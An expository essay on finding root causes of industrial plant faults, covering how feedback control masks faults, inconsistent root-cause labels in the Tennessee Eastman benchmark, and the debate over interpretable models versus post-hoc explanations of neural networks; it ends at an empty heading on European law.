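# Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations for finding the root causes of industrial faults

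## Faults, symptoms and root causes in a controlled plant

Industrial fault diagnosis means finding out, from a plant's instrument readings, what has gone wrong and where it began. In chemical plants, power stations and water works, computers already make the routine adjustments, opening and closing valves to keep temperatures, pressures and levels where they should be, but people still do most of the work of handling abnormal events. In *A review of process fault detection and diagnosis*, Venkatasubramanian, Rengaswamy and colleagues divide this work into noticing the event in time, tracing its cause and bringing the plant back to a safe state. They explain that people often do it badly because a large plant can have 1,500 variables that refresh every few seconds, the operator has to decide quickly, and some of the readings come from faulty sensors.

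Software can do part of the work of tracing symptoms to a root cause. One approach uses a model whose reasoning an engineer can read and check, such as a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached. The other trains an opaque model, usually a deep neural network, on recorded plant data, then applies a separate method that scores how much each reading contributed to the output. Developers of both approaches offer the operator a cause, but they mean quite different things by the word, and their results are hard to interpret without knowing which meaning they use.

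Control engineers mostly use "fault" to mean an unpermitted departure of equipment, a material or a sensor from its proper condition, such as scale on a heating surface, feed of the wrong composition or a thermometer that reads high. A symptom is a measurable deviation that the fault produces, often far from the fault. The root cause is the fault whose removal would have prevented the symptoms. The International Federation of Automatic Control's *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management* distinguishes detection, which establishes that something is wrong and when, from diagnosis, which establishes the fault's type, location and size.

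Venkatasubramanian and colleagues instead follow an older definition, in which the "fault" is the abnormality itself, such as a high reactor temperature, and the failed coolant pump behind it is the root cause. The IFAC usage has the advantage of separating what needs repair from what set off the alarm. Deciding where to stop tracing causes is also difficult. *Survey on Models and Techniques for Root-Cause Analysis* (Solé, Muntés-Mulero and colleagues, 2017) defines root causes as events that cause other events but are not caused by any, and root-cause analysis as inferring the set of faults behind a given set of symptoms. Taken literally, this definition of a root cause excludes almost everything in a plant. Warm cooling water may be caused by a broken fan in the cooling tower, for example, but the fan broke for a reason too. In practice, someone draws a boundary around the plant and treats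 any cause that enters from outside as a root cause.

Misdiagnosing a fault can kill people. In November 2014, operators at DuPont's insecticide plant in La Porte, Texas, were trying to clear a pipe of methyl mercaptan, a highly toxic raw material that had formed an ice-like solid with water. They warmed the pipe with hot water and left two valves open to vent piping so that the expanding chemical could escape. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chemical Safety Board Uncovers Flaws at the DuPont Insecticide Plant* (2015) describes what followed. At 2:45 in the morning, the level in the storage tank began to fall because the blockage had melted and liquid was running into the vent piping. High-pressure alarms went off in the control room. Liquid had collected in that piping for years, and operators had daily instructions to drain it, so they assumed this routine problem had caused the alarms.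 Two workers went to drain the pipes, and methyl mercaptan poured out and filled the building with vapour. Both died, as did two of the four colleagues who answered the distress call.

Detection worked that night, since the alarms sounded, but the diagnosis was wrong, and the normal response to the wrong cause put two people next to an open valve. The falling tank level could have distinguished the two explanations, but that reading belonged to another part of the plant. In the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Releases Final Report into Fatal 2014 Incident* (2019), however, the lead investigator blames the release on a flawed engineering design and inadequate safeguards, and lists troubleshooting among several shortcomings that made it worse.

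### A plant with two cooling valves

A much smaller plant, with a reactor and a condenser, is enough to show why diagnosis is difficult. The reaction gives off heat, which is carried away by cooling water flowing through a jacket around the reactor. Vapour from the reactor passes to the condenser, where water from the same supply cools it back to liquid. The reactor and the condenser each have a thermometer, a valve on its cooling-water line, and a controller that opens the valve when more cooling is needed. A control loop consists of a sensor, a controller and an actuator (here the valve) that together hold a quantity at its target. *From Detection to Action* (2026) uses a reactor with a cooling loop like this one and two other loops that control the inlet flow and the liquid level.

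Suppose operators notice that a reactor's cooling valve is open wider than usual. Three possible causes are warm supply water, deposits fouling the reactor jacket, and a reactor thermometer that reads high. In the classification of Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, warm water and fouling are changes in process parameters, while the thermometer error belongs with malfunctioning sensors and actuators. Their remaining class, structural change, includes stuck valves and leaking pipes. The three possible causes here need different repairs. If the water is warm, someone has to inspect the cooling tower. If the jacket is fouled, it has to be cleaned, and if the thermometer is biased, it has to be recalibrated, which may take minutes.

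A little arithmetic shows what each cause does. Once the plant has settled, the cooling water removes all the heat that the reaction produces. The water warms up as it does so, and the heat also needs a temperature difference to push it through the jacket wall. If the water in the jacket is well mixed, the reactor temperature T is

T = W + Q/(cF) + Q/K

where W is the temperature of the supply water, Q the heat of reaction, c the heat capacity of water, F the flow through the valve, and K a measure of how easily heat crosses the jacket wall. Take round numbers: a supply at 20 °C, 840 kilowatts of heat, a flow of 10 kilograms per second, and a K of 21 kilowatts per degree. The water then warms by 20 degrees, the wall accounts for another 40, and the reactor sits at its target of 80 °C.

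### How the controller hides the fault

Suppose the cooling water supply warms to 24 °C. If the valve stayed fixed, the reactor would settle at 84 °C and the change would be obvious from its temperature. Instead, as the reading rises above 80 °C, the controller opens the valve until the flow reaches 12.5 kilograms per second. At that flow the water warms by only 16 degrees on its way through, which exactly offsets the four extra degrees it arrived with. The reactor returns to 80 °C, so its thermometer shows nothing unusual.

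Fouling that cuts K by about 9% adds the same four degrees, this time at the wall, and the valve ends up in the same position. A thermometer that reads four degrees high also moves the valve there, even though the cooling is working normally. The controller responds to the high reading by opening the valve until the reading is 80, when the reactor is really at 76.

| After the plant settles | Normal | Warm supply | Fouled jacket | Thermometer reads high |
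|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor temperature, as read (°C) | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Reactor temperature, true (°C) | 80 | 80 | 80 | 76 |
| Cooling water to reactor (kg/s) | 10 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Condenser cooling valve | usual | wider | usual | usual |

The table assumes that the reaction heat stays constant, that the supply pumps hold their pressure when the reactor draws more water, and that a slightly cooler reactor doesn't affect the condenser. Real plants don't meet these assumptions exactly, but the pattern still holds. The reactor's own instruments give identical readings under all three causes. An operator can identify warm supply water from the condenser valve, because the water supply is the only item on the list that the two vessels share. None of the values in the table that an operator can read distinguishes fouling from a biased thermometer. Telling those two apart takes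 a second thermometer or a look at the history, since deposits build up over weeks and a sensor can go wrong overnight.

Venkatasubramanian and colleagues call a diagnosis complete if the list of suspects includes the actual fault, and say it has good resolution if the list is short. With an undisturbed condenser valve, "fouling or a faulty thermometer" is complete and as short as these instruments allow. Software that names only one of the two either chooses arbitrarily or relies on how often each has happened before.

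The controller can hide the fault only until the valve is fully open. If the fully open valve passes 16 kilograms per second, the controller can compensate for supply temperatures up to 27.5 °C. At 30 °C the valve cannot open any further, and the reactor settles at 82.5 °C (hotter in reality, because most reactions speed up as they warm and so release more heat). *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) describes the same sequence in a fouled reactor, where the cooling valve opens further and further until it saturates, and the temperature starts to rise only then. An alarm on temperature alone would not go off while the fault was growing and still easy to deal with.

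Engineers have long known about this masking. *Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software* (2013), which works with a model helicopter, treats it as a general property of feedback that control weakens the visible effect of a fault and so makes the fault harder to detect. Sensor faults differ a little, because the controller passes the sensor's error on to the plant. *OperAItor* (2026) describes a simulated process in which a pressure sensor became biased at minute 15. A statistic that measures how badly the readings fit their usual relationships with one another responded first. A larger response came only at about minute 47, after the false reading had passed through the controller, in a statistic that measures how far the whole plant has moved from its normal operating state.

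Feedback also affects the data from which software learns. Opening the cooling valve by hand cools the reactor, but in the plant's records a wide-open valve tends to coincide with a warm reactor, because the controller opens the valve in response to warmth. *Data Quality Over Quantity* (2022) illustrates this reversal with a distillation column, where sending more liquid back to the top of the column (the reflux) makes the product purer. Data from the column under control showed a negative correlation between reflux and purity, because both the operators and the controller raised the reflux whenever purity fell. A model that fits such records well may have the direction of influence backwards.

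### Four things that people call the root cause

Papers on diagnosis use "root cause" to mean at least four things: the physical fault, the first measured deviation, the largest deviation, and the variable that an intervention should change. These may coincide in a simple machine, but they mostly differ in the cooled reactor.

The physical fault is the warm water, the deposits or the thermometer's bias. It passes the test in the definition. For example, if the supply is cooled back to 20 °C, the valve returns to its usual position by itself. No instrument in the example plant measures the supply temperature, the thickness of the deposits or the error of the thermometer, so a method that can only rank measured variables cannot identify the fault.

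The first variable to deviate can point to the root cause, because causes come before their effects, but which variable deviates first depends on thresholds, how often the instruments report and the size of the vessels, as well as on the fault. With a biased thermometer, this method works rather well, because the reactor temperature reading moves first and comes from the broken instrument. With a fouled jacket, the same reading moves first, by a fraction of a degree, but it is only a symptom. If the fouling is slow, the controller may correct each tiny rise before it stands out from the noise, and the valve will be the first variable to cross an alarm limit. With warm supply water, either temperature could move first, depending on which vessel responds faster.

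In all three cases, the largest deviation is in the reactor's cooling flow, which has risen by a quarter while the temperature reading has not changed. This is probably the worst of the four candidates. The rise is the same for every cause on the list, and in two of the three cases it keeps the reactor safe. An operator who mistook the valve for the cause and forced it back to its old position would push the reactor to 84 °C.

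Which variable to change depends on what the operator wants. Ending the problem requires removing the physical fault, but keeping the plant running in the meantime may require changing something that was never abnormal. For example, when the supply is at 30 °C and the valve is fully open, feeding the reactor slightly less cuts the heat of reaction by about 5% and brings the reactor back to 80 °C. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control* recommends the same change for a fouled reactor whose valve has saturated, even though the feed rate is not the root cause of the fouling. If the thermometer is at fault, however, cutting the feed loses production to cool a reactor that is already too cold.

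### The Tennessee Eastman Process

Researchers in this field mostly test their methods on simulations, because real plants seldom fail and their owners seldom publish data from the failures. They most often use the Tennessee Eastman Process, which Downs and Vogel, engineers at the Eastman company, published in 1993 as a challenge to academics who design control systems. As *Controlled-Variable Selection based on Chaos Theory for the Tennessee Eastman Plant* (2021) explains, Downs and Vogel released it as computer code without the underlying equations. All four reactions in the process give off heat, and the reactor is unstable without control.

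The plant makes two liquid products, which Downs and Vogel called G and H, from four gases, A, C, D and E. *SensorSCAN* (2022) also lists an inert gas, B, and a by-product, F. The plant has five main units. The gases react in the reactor, and a condenser partly liquefies its output. A separator splits liquid from vapour, a compressor sends the vapour back to the reactor, and a stripper cleans the liquid product. The reactor and the condenser each have a cooling-water valve, so the two-valve plant above is in effect a small piece of this one. In the simulation's base case, as *Combining SHAP and Causal Analysis for Interpretable Fault Detection in Industrial Processes* (2025) lists it, the reactor runs at 120.4 °C with its cooling valve about 41% open, so the controller can open the valve much further to keep a fault from showing in the reactor temperature.

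*Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring* (2026) divides the 41 measurements, XMEAS(1) to XMEAS(41), into 22 continuous ones, such as flows, pressures and temperatures, and 19 chemical compositions. The compositions come from analysers that report only every six or fifteen minutes and with a delay, so a fault that begins as a change in composition can show up first in another measurement. The manipulated variables, XMV(1) to XMV(12), are mostly valve positions. Many data sets leave out the twelfth, the speed of the reactor's stirrer, which gives the total of 52 variables common in the literature.

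Downs and Vogel also defined 20 disturbances that a user can switch on. Numbers 1 to 7 are sudden steps, such as the loss of a feed. Numbers 8 to 12 are random variations, 13 is a slow drift in the reaction, and 14 and 15 are sticking cooling-water valves. The original description did not explain 16 to 20, but *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes* (Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues, 2026) identifies four of them, including altered heat transfer in the reactor. Some data sets add a twenty-first, a valve that stays fixed in one position. Researchers use "fault" and "disturbance" more or less interchangeably for all of these. The benchmark is still in regular use after three decades, recently in *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* (2026).

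The Tennessee Eastman process has clear examples of masking, in which the controllers hide a fault by compensating for it. Disturbance 5 is a step change in the temperature of the condenser's cooling water. *Fault Detection and Identification using Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) reports that all the measurements return to their set points after about ten hours, and only the condenser's cooling-water valve stays displaced. The standard recording runs for 40 hours after the fault begins, so for roughly the last 30 hours only one of the 52 variables shows the fault. Disturbance 4, the same change in the reactor's cooling water, behaves similarly. *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* (2026) uses it as a test case because the cooling loop compensates for it by moving the valve.

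### What counts as the right answer

The simulation is attractive because the experimenter knows which disturbance is active, and can therefore check whether a method has detected a fault and identified the disturbance correctly. This knowledge is not enough to check a method that gives a measured variable as the root cause. The benchmark does not specify which variable is the root cause of each disturbance, so researchers have had to make their own lists.

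Disturbances 4 and 11 both change the temperature of the cooling water entering the reactor jacket, 4 as a step and 11 at random. None of the 41 measurements records that temperature. *SCCAM* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2023) nevertheless gives reactor temperature as the "true root cause" of disturbance 11, citing an earlier study. By the paper's own description, the inlet water affects the reactor temperature, which makes the reactor temperature a symptom. In disturbance 10, the temperature of feed C varies and influences the stripper temperature, which the paper likewise names as the root cause. For disturbance 4, *Root-KGD* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2024) notes that no variable measures the inlet temperature and uses the flow of reactor cooling water instead. *Plant-wide fault and disturbance screening* (2019) takes the temperature of the water leaving the jacket as the measurement closest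 to the source.

All three answers for this one physical event are defensible. The outlet temperature is physically closest to the fault, the cooling flow shows the most lasting change, and the reactor temperature is what the operators care about. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (2026) avoids choosing among them by making the disturbance itself, "reactor cooling-water inlet temperature", the right answer from a list of six conditions. However, this method can only find faults that are already on the list.

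Other root-cause labels are even less precise. *ABIGX* (Zhuo, Qian and colleagues, 2023) lists reactor temperature, cooling-water flow and cooling-water outlet temperature as the root variables of disturbance 14, the sticking cooling-water valve. The sticking valve disturbs all three, but it acts directly only on the flow. *MOSAIC* (2026) calls the flow of feed A in stream 1 the primary fault variable of disturbance 1, but that disturbance changes the composition of stream 4, which is a different pipe.

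How much the choice matters is clear from the scores that Gravanis and colleagues publish for disturbance 11. They trained a neural network to recognise the disturbances and applied two attribution methods, Integrated Gradients and SHAP, to find which inputs had driven its decision. Integrated Gradients put the cooling-water flow on top, with a normalised score of 5.01 against 4.34 for reactor temperature. SHAP reversed the order, with 5.74 for reactor temperature and 4.00 for the flow. Outlet temperature came third in both. Now mark the top answer of each method by the four conventions, carrying over to disturbance 11 those that their authors applied to its close relatives:

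| Accepted root cause | Convention of | Integrated Gradients | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor temperature | Li and colleagues | wrong | right |
| Cooling-water flow | Chen and colleagues | right | wrong |
| Cooling-water outlet temperature | *Plant-wide fault and disturbance screening* | wrong | wrong |
| Any of the three | Zhuo and colleagues | right | right |

Every row uses the same network, data and attributions. If a paper reported one of these rows as its root-cause accuracy, the figure would reflect its choice of label as much as the quality of its method.

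The chance that a random guess is correct also varies. Li and colleagues accept one variable out of 22, so a random guess succeeds about 5% of the time. Zhuo and colleagues accept three of 33 variables for disturbance 14, so the chance is 9%. For a guess among six named conditions, it is 17%. The choice of inputs can also rule out some answers. Li and colleagues use only continuous measurements, so their method could not have identified the cooling valve.

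More serious, I think many engineers would say, is that different faults share the same labels.

Reactor temperature is an accepted answer for both warm inlet water and a sticking valve, and Gravanis and colleagues found the same three variables prominent for the faults that act on the reactor in general. A method could therefore name reactor temperature every time and score perfectly without ever distinguishing a cooling-tower problem from a valve problem, and the operator would learn only what the temperature display already showed. Li and Groth (2026) warn in *Toward Trustworthy Diagnostic Reasoning for AI-Based Fault Diagnosis in Safety-Critical Systems* that strong benchmark results can coexist with weak localisation of the root cause, and that even a correct fault label may not be enough to act on.

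Variable labels still have some use. Chen and colleagues note that variables with high contributions are not necessarily root causes but do narrow the search, and going from 52 variables to three around the reactor jacket saves an engineer time. The labels are also much safer when an instrument is located at the fault. Disturbance 6 is the loss of feed A, and XMEAS(1) measures the flow of feed A. Zhuo and colleagues accept both that measurement and the valve that controls it as correct answers, and both are reasonable. A correct answer on disturbance 6 is therefore decent evidence that a method has found the source, while a correct answer on 4, 11 or 14 may only mean that it has found the agreed symptom. An average over all the disturbances mixes the two kinds of result, and a reader can separate them only if the paper prints its labels.

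## How interpretable models differ from explained ones

Suppose two programs monitor the plant with two cooling valves, and both correctly report warm supply water. One consists of a few rules that an engineer wrote, such as "if both cooling valves open wider than usual, suspect the supply". The other is a neural network with thousands of learned weights, and a separate program marks the reactor's cooling flow as the reading that contributed most to the network's answer. The two screens look similar. But when an answer seems wrong, an engineer can find and correct the bad rule in the first program, whereas for the network the engineer has only the separate program's explanation, which may also be wrong.

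The rules have ante-hoc interpretability, meaning that people can read and check the model's own reasoning. The second program supplies a post-hoc explanation, an account of a trained model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. Ante-hoc interpretability is a property of the model itself, so people can still apply post-hoc methods to an interpretable model. Maged, Haridy and Shen (2024) note in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Accurate Fault Detection and Diagnosis* that engineers do this, for instance by shuffling one input of a decision tree and measuring how much the error grows.

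Designers usually make a model readable by keeping it simple, for example by using a short decision tree or a formula that weights only a few inputs. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) also allows other restrictions, such as requiring a model to obey known physics. For the cooled reactor, a designer might require that warmer supply water never lower the predicted cooling flow. Rudin thinks no single definition of interpretability can suit every field, and describes a spectrum from fully transparent models to lightly restricted ones.

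Not all writers on fault diagnosis use "ante-hoc" and "post-hoc" this way. Gravanis and colleagues follow an earlier survey in which ante-hoc methods are part of a neural network and post-hoc methods are applied after training. They add that ante-hoc results mostly help the machine-learning engineer tuning the network, while post-hoc results help the person who knows the plant. This nearly reverses the usual claim for readable models, but it follows from what they count as ante-hoc, since a neural network's inner weights are of little use to an operator. Their scheme leaves out Bayesian networks drawn by plant engineers, although Li and colleagues treat such networks as the common example of ante-hoc interpretability. When a paper on fault diagnosis calls its method ante-hoc, it helps to check whether the word applies to the whole model or to one component.

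### Faithful, plausible, or true of the plant

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process, from its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) points out that an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful and whether or not the model was correct. Both papers are about natural language processing. In an industrial plant, causal validity also matters, which is how accurately the explanation describes what happened in the plant.

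In the cooled reactor, an explanation can be faithful to the model even when the model's diagnosis is wrong. Suppose the plant's records contain many episodes of warm supply water and none of fouling. A network trained on them could learn to report warm supply whenever the reactor's cooling flow rises, without using the condenser valve. If the jacket then fouls and the flow rises by a quarter, the network reports warm supply, and an attribution method attributes that result entirely to the cooling flow. The explanation is faithful because the network used only the flow, but an operator who acts on it will inspect the cooling tower when the fault is in the jacket.

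A month later the cooling water supply really does warm up. This time a different explanation method attributes the network's diagnosis to both cooling valves, as an engineer would. The explanation is plausible and fits what happened in the plant, but it misrepresents how the network reached the diagnosis. Nobody reading it would suspect that the network will misdiagnose the next fouled jacket as warm water. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when legal consequences depend on it, and the same seems true when repairs do.

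Plausibility is the easiest of these properties to test, because it only requires someone who knows the plant. Gravanis and colleagues grouped the Tennessee Eastman disturbances by the part of the plant each affects, then checked whether the highlighted variables made sense for that part. For disturbance 8, a random variation in the composition of a feed, SHAP ranked the compressor's work and the temperature of the separator's cooling water highest, while Integrated Gradients ranked the temperature and valve of the reactor's cooling water highest. The researchers judged SHAP more informative because its top variables had moved further from normal. This is a reasonable judgement about the plant, but it cannot show which method better describes the network.

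To test whether explanations are faithful, researchers have to interfere with the model, for example by replacing the network's learned weights with random numbers. If the explanations stay the same, they cannot be describing anything the network learned, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) holds that methods which fail this check explain nothing about the model. Some popular methods fail it. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites a study that found intuitively reassuring explanations for untrained models. Passing the check doesn't prove faithfulness, however. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls measuring faithfulness an open problem, because researchers cannot observe a model's reasoning directly and the substitutes they measure rest on different assumptions.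 In fault diagnosis, Li and Groth find that researchers have done too little to evaluate whether explanations are faithful, physically meaningful and relevant to operators.

The explanation from a fully readable model is always faithful, because the engineer reads exactly what produces the answer. This doesn't guarantee that the model is causally valid, since an engineer can write a false rule and the software will follow it exactly.

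### Models near the line

Most diagnostic models fall between a handful of rules and complete opacity. A practical way to place a model in this range is to check whether an engineer who thinks an answer is wrong can find the part of the model that caused the error.

A Bayesian network with 300 nodes, each with two states and most with three direct causes, needs roughly 2,400 probabilities, because a node with three causes needs one for each of the eight combinations of their states. Rudin estimates that a person can handle about seven things at once, so nobody can hold such a network in mind or predict its answers. But each node's table of probabilities covers only a few neighbouring parts of the plant. An engineer who knows the reactor can check how likely the cooling valve is to open wide when the jacket is fouled, without reading the other tables. Rudin similarly allows that a large set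 of rules may still give a small explanation for any one answer. I would call the network interpretable for checking its contents but much less so for following its conclusions. Software that picks out the few nodes behind one diagnosis therefore produces a post-hoc explanation of a readable model.

A network that software learned wholly from plant records has a different weakness. Its arrows may not run from causes to effects. Feedback in the records may lead the software to draw an arrow from the cooling valve to the reactor temperature, as if opening the valve heated the reactor, and some conclusions drawn from that arrow will be false. Hatherley and colleagues borrow a distinction between inference opacity, when experts cannot say why a model gives a certain output for a certain input, and training opacity, when they cannot say how the data led to the model's parameters. A small learned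 network, perhaps with only ten nodes, has little inference opacity and so counts as interpretable even when it contains such an error. An engineer can at least inspect its conclusions, see the arrow and object to it, whereas a neural network can contain the same mistake without anyone noticing.

Attention is harder to classify as interpretable or explained. An attention mechanism is a part of a neural network that computes weights for each input and uses them to strengthen some internal values and weaken others. Li and colleagues built their SCCAM network around one and call the result ante-hoc interpretable. The network takes in a grid of 22 measured variables over time. Its filters leave the size of the grid unchanged, so every internal cell still corresponds to one variable at one moment. After the network applies the attention weights, Li and colleagues average the grid into a heat map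 and take the variable with the highest value as the root cause. This requires neither a second program nor an engineer's knowledge of the plant.

The heat map comes from inside the computation, which is an advantage over an outside guess, but it shows only part of that computation. The grid passes through further layers of learned weights before the network outputs a fault name, and the map doesn't show what those layers do. Rudin makes this objection with a photograph of a dog. The attention map that supports "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the one that supports "transverse flute", so neither explains why the network chose one label over the other. Similarly, an engineer who sees the reactor temperature highlighted beside a wrong diagnosis can't tell from the map what to correct. Li and Groth also warn that attention weights are not automatically causal or physically meaningful.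 SCCAM is an opaque model with an attribution built in. So is the network in *Robust and Interpretable Deep Learning Fault Diagnosis in Complex Chemical Processes* (2026), which Ewuzie, Gunasekaran and colleagues present as interpretable because its attention mechanism highlights influential variables.

Nguyen and Chioua (2024), in *Interpretable Propagation Path Neural Network for Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, get closer to a readable model. They start from published accounts of how each fault spreads from variable to variable. The path for disturbance 6, the loss of feed A, runs from the feed's flow and valve through the reactor to the compressor. Each path becomes part of a graph neural network, in which each node represents one plant variable and values pass only along the links between nodes. The score for each fault depends only on the nodes in that fault's path, so an unrelated reading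 elsewhere in the plant cannot affect it.

When feed A failed in a test, the network identified the fault from the first sample, three minutes in. In the layer that processes the measurements directly, the feed's flow and valve stood out, as an engineer would hope. Nodes further along the path stood out in the next layer, but this does not show that the fault had reached that part of the plant, because the layer passes values along the path by design and those nodes would stand out either way. The inputs also record the size of each deviation but not its direction, so the internal values cannot show whether a temperature was high or low.

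This network passes the test in part, because an engineer can correct its paths but not its learned weights. Its causal validity depends on where the paths came from. Nguyen and Chioua took them from studies that had inferred them with statistical methods, and used only eight faults because there are no established paths to check against. The network also has no path for a fault that nobody has described yet.

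Secrecy can also make a readable model opaque. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether someone will reoffend. Its documentation suggests that people could follow the calculation if the company published it. Similarly, a water works cannot read the diagnostic rules in a product it buys if the supplier keeps them secret, however simple they are.

### Rudin's objection to explaining opaque models

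Rudin's paper is the best-known argument for preferring interpretable models. She argues that an explanation of an opaque model is never fully faithful to it, that interpretable models need not be less accurate, and that people should therefore use interpretable models when the stakes are high.

A post-hoc explanation that is simpler than the original model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that reproduced everything the model computes would equal the model and make the original unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the user doesn't know which ones.

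An explanation can match all of a model's outputs and still rely on different inputs. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race played a part in it, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. Because the two cooling valves move together whenever the supply warms, an explanation could similarly name one valve when the model used the other.

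However, Rudin rather quickly treats incomplete explanations as wrong ones. The statement "had the cooling flow been 10 kilograms per second instead of 12.5, the network would have reported no fault" leaves out nearly everything about the network, but it may be exactly true, and anyone can check it by running the network again. Rudin's complaint about such statements, known as counterfactual explanations, is mostly that they do too little, because they don't help a person combine the model's output with information the model lacks.

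I think Hatherley and colleagues give the better reply. They accept that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model's reasoning but deny that this makes them useless. Human experts often explain their judgements in ways that don't match how they reached them, and other people rely on those explanations anyway. Their main evidence is a study of radiologists looking for lung lesions on X-rays. Teams of radiologists and AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when a map showed which parts of the image had influenced the AI than without the map. With the map, the radiologists were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. Hatherley and colleagues also cite less encouraging experiments, including one in which people and AI performed worse together with explanations than without them.

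It isn't clear how far the X-ray result applies in a control room. A radiologist can look at the marked patch and judge independently whether it shows a lesion. An operator who sees the cooling flow marked learns that the reading matters, but could already see that it was high and still cannot see the deposits inside the jacket.

### Whether readable models are less accurate

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. The claim is strongest for structured data whose inputs are meaningful on their own, such as a person's age or number of past offences. Rudin argues that simple methods usually do about as well as complex ones on such data when it is properly prepared. For example, three short rules about age, sex and past offences predict reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

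Rudin's industrial example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The data included free-text repair tickets and accounting records for cables going back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Much larger gains came from reading the models, noticing false assumptions about the data, and processing the data again. The most accurate final models were sparse and had meaningful inputs.

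Plant data only partly fit this description. Every measurement has a name and a unit, which favours Rudin's argument, but a fault often appears as a pattern across many measurements over time. Nguyen and Chioua's network takes in 52 variables at 20 successive moments, or 1,040 numbers, and few of them mean much alone. Someone would have to turn them into quantities such as "how far the valve has drifted since last week" before a short list of rules could use them. Rudin concedes that building interpretable models takes expertise and effort. Maged and colleagues observe that post-hoc methods are more common in fault detection, and read this as a preference for performance over interpretability. Engineers with that preference must expect interpretable models to perform worse, but their choices don't measure how much performance is lost.

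Nguyen and Chioua come closer to measuring it by training their path network and three opaque ones on the same Tennessee Eastman data. One of the opaque networks is also a graph network, but it uses a diagram of the whole process instead of separate fault paths. The others are an LSTM, which keeps a memory of earlier readings, and a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the data. The table gives the percentage of samples each network classified correctly on the validation runs used to choose the final model and on the test runs.

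| Network | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network with whole-process diagram | 93.9 | 95.5 |
| Propagation-path network | 91.9 | 92.9 |
| LSTM | 93.9 | 91.4 |
| Convolutional network | 88.3 | 87.7 |

On the test runs, the path network scores 2.6 points below the best opaque network and above the other two. Nguyen and Chioua suggest that the whole-process network gains from information outside the fault paths. If so, the 2.6 points would be a real loss of performance from making the network readable. But each fault had only two validation runs and two test runs. The LSTM scores two points above the path network on validation and one and a half points below it on the test, so gaps of this size could easily be chance. The path network is also only partly readable, so the result can't show how much performance a fully readable model would lose.

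The accuracy figures for attention networks are even less relevant, because none of these networks is readable in Rudin's sense. With plenty of examples of every fault, SCCAM classified 98.00% of samples correctly, against 97.42% for the best of four other ways of training a neural network. With only 20 training examples of each fault, it scored 72.16% and the best rival 65.45%. This improvement came mostly from a training objective that pulls examples of the same fault together, and owes little to the heat map. Li and colleagues also tried a network with attention but a conventional training objective, and in the 20-example test it scored 9.09%, the same as random guessing among the 11 conditions. Attention may well help accuracy in some cases. Ewuzie and colleagues report that it raised the accuracy of their network from 85% to 90%, while a method for combining uncertain evidence raised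 it to 91%.

A proper test of Rudin's claim would compare a Bayesian network or a short decision tree with a deep network on the same runs of the same faults. Neither Nguyen and Chioua's comparison nor the one in which SCCAM came out ahead includes a Bayesian network or a short decision tree. Results from separate papers cannot replace such a test because their data differ. Li and colleagues used ten faults, 22 variables and a reading every 36 seconds, while Nguyen and Chioua used eight faults, 52 variables and a reading every three minutes. All of these percentages also measure how often a method named the fault correctly, not how often it found where the fault began.

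Even that test would miss part of Rudin's argument. The advantage of readable models in New York came from going back to repair the data, which researchers never do when they compare algorithms on a fixed benchmark.

### Whether high stakes settle the choice

Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy an opaque model if an interpretable one performs equally well. A weaker proposal would require any organisation that introduces an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Rudin accepts that some high-stakes applications may need a completely opaque model, but has not yet encountered such an application.

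The choice is harder when the models do not perform equally well. High stakes make every wrong diagnosis more serious, whatever kind of model produced it. Based on Nguyen and Chioua's test figures, the whole-process network would misclassify 45 of 1,000 samples and the path network 71. The path network would be safer only if its users caught over 26 more errors than users of the whole-process network would. This may be realistic, since interpretable models are meant to help people catch errors, but classification accuracy does not measure it. Rudin's weaker proposal seems more useful for industrial plants because it would at least produce the comparisons that researchers have not made.

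Another reply is that people can justify relying on a system without knowing how it reaches its outputs. Hatherley and colleagues say that information about a system's reliability, training data and known weak points can support a doctor's decision to accept or override its output. A hospital that reads thousands of X-rays can quickly build a record of how reliable a system is. A chemical plant may see a given serious fault once in ten years, or never, so its engineers have a much smaller record to rely on and more reason to check how the system reached its output.

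Rudin also argues that people often know something the model doesn't, and that this knowledge is hard to combine with an opaque model's output. COMPAS, for example, doesn't take the seriousness of the current crime as an input, so judges have to combine it with the score themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know this. The argument suits control rooms well. At La Porte, the decisive reading came from another part of the plant. An operator can find out which readings any program takes in, but if the program is opaque, it is hard to work out how much an additional fact, such as a falling tank level or a thermometer replaced last night, should change its answer.

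### What European law requires

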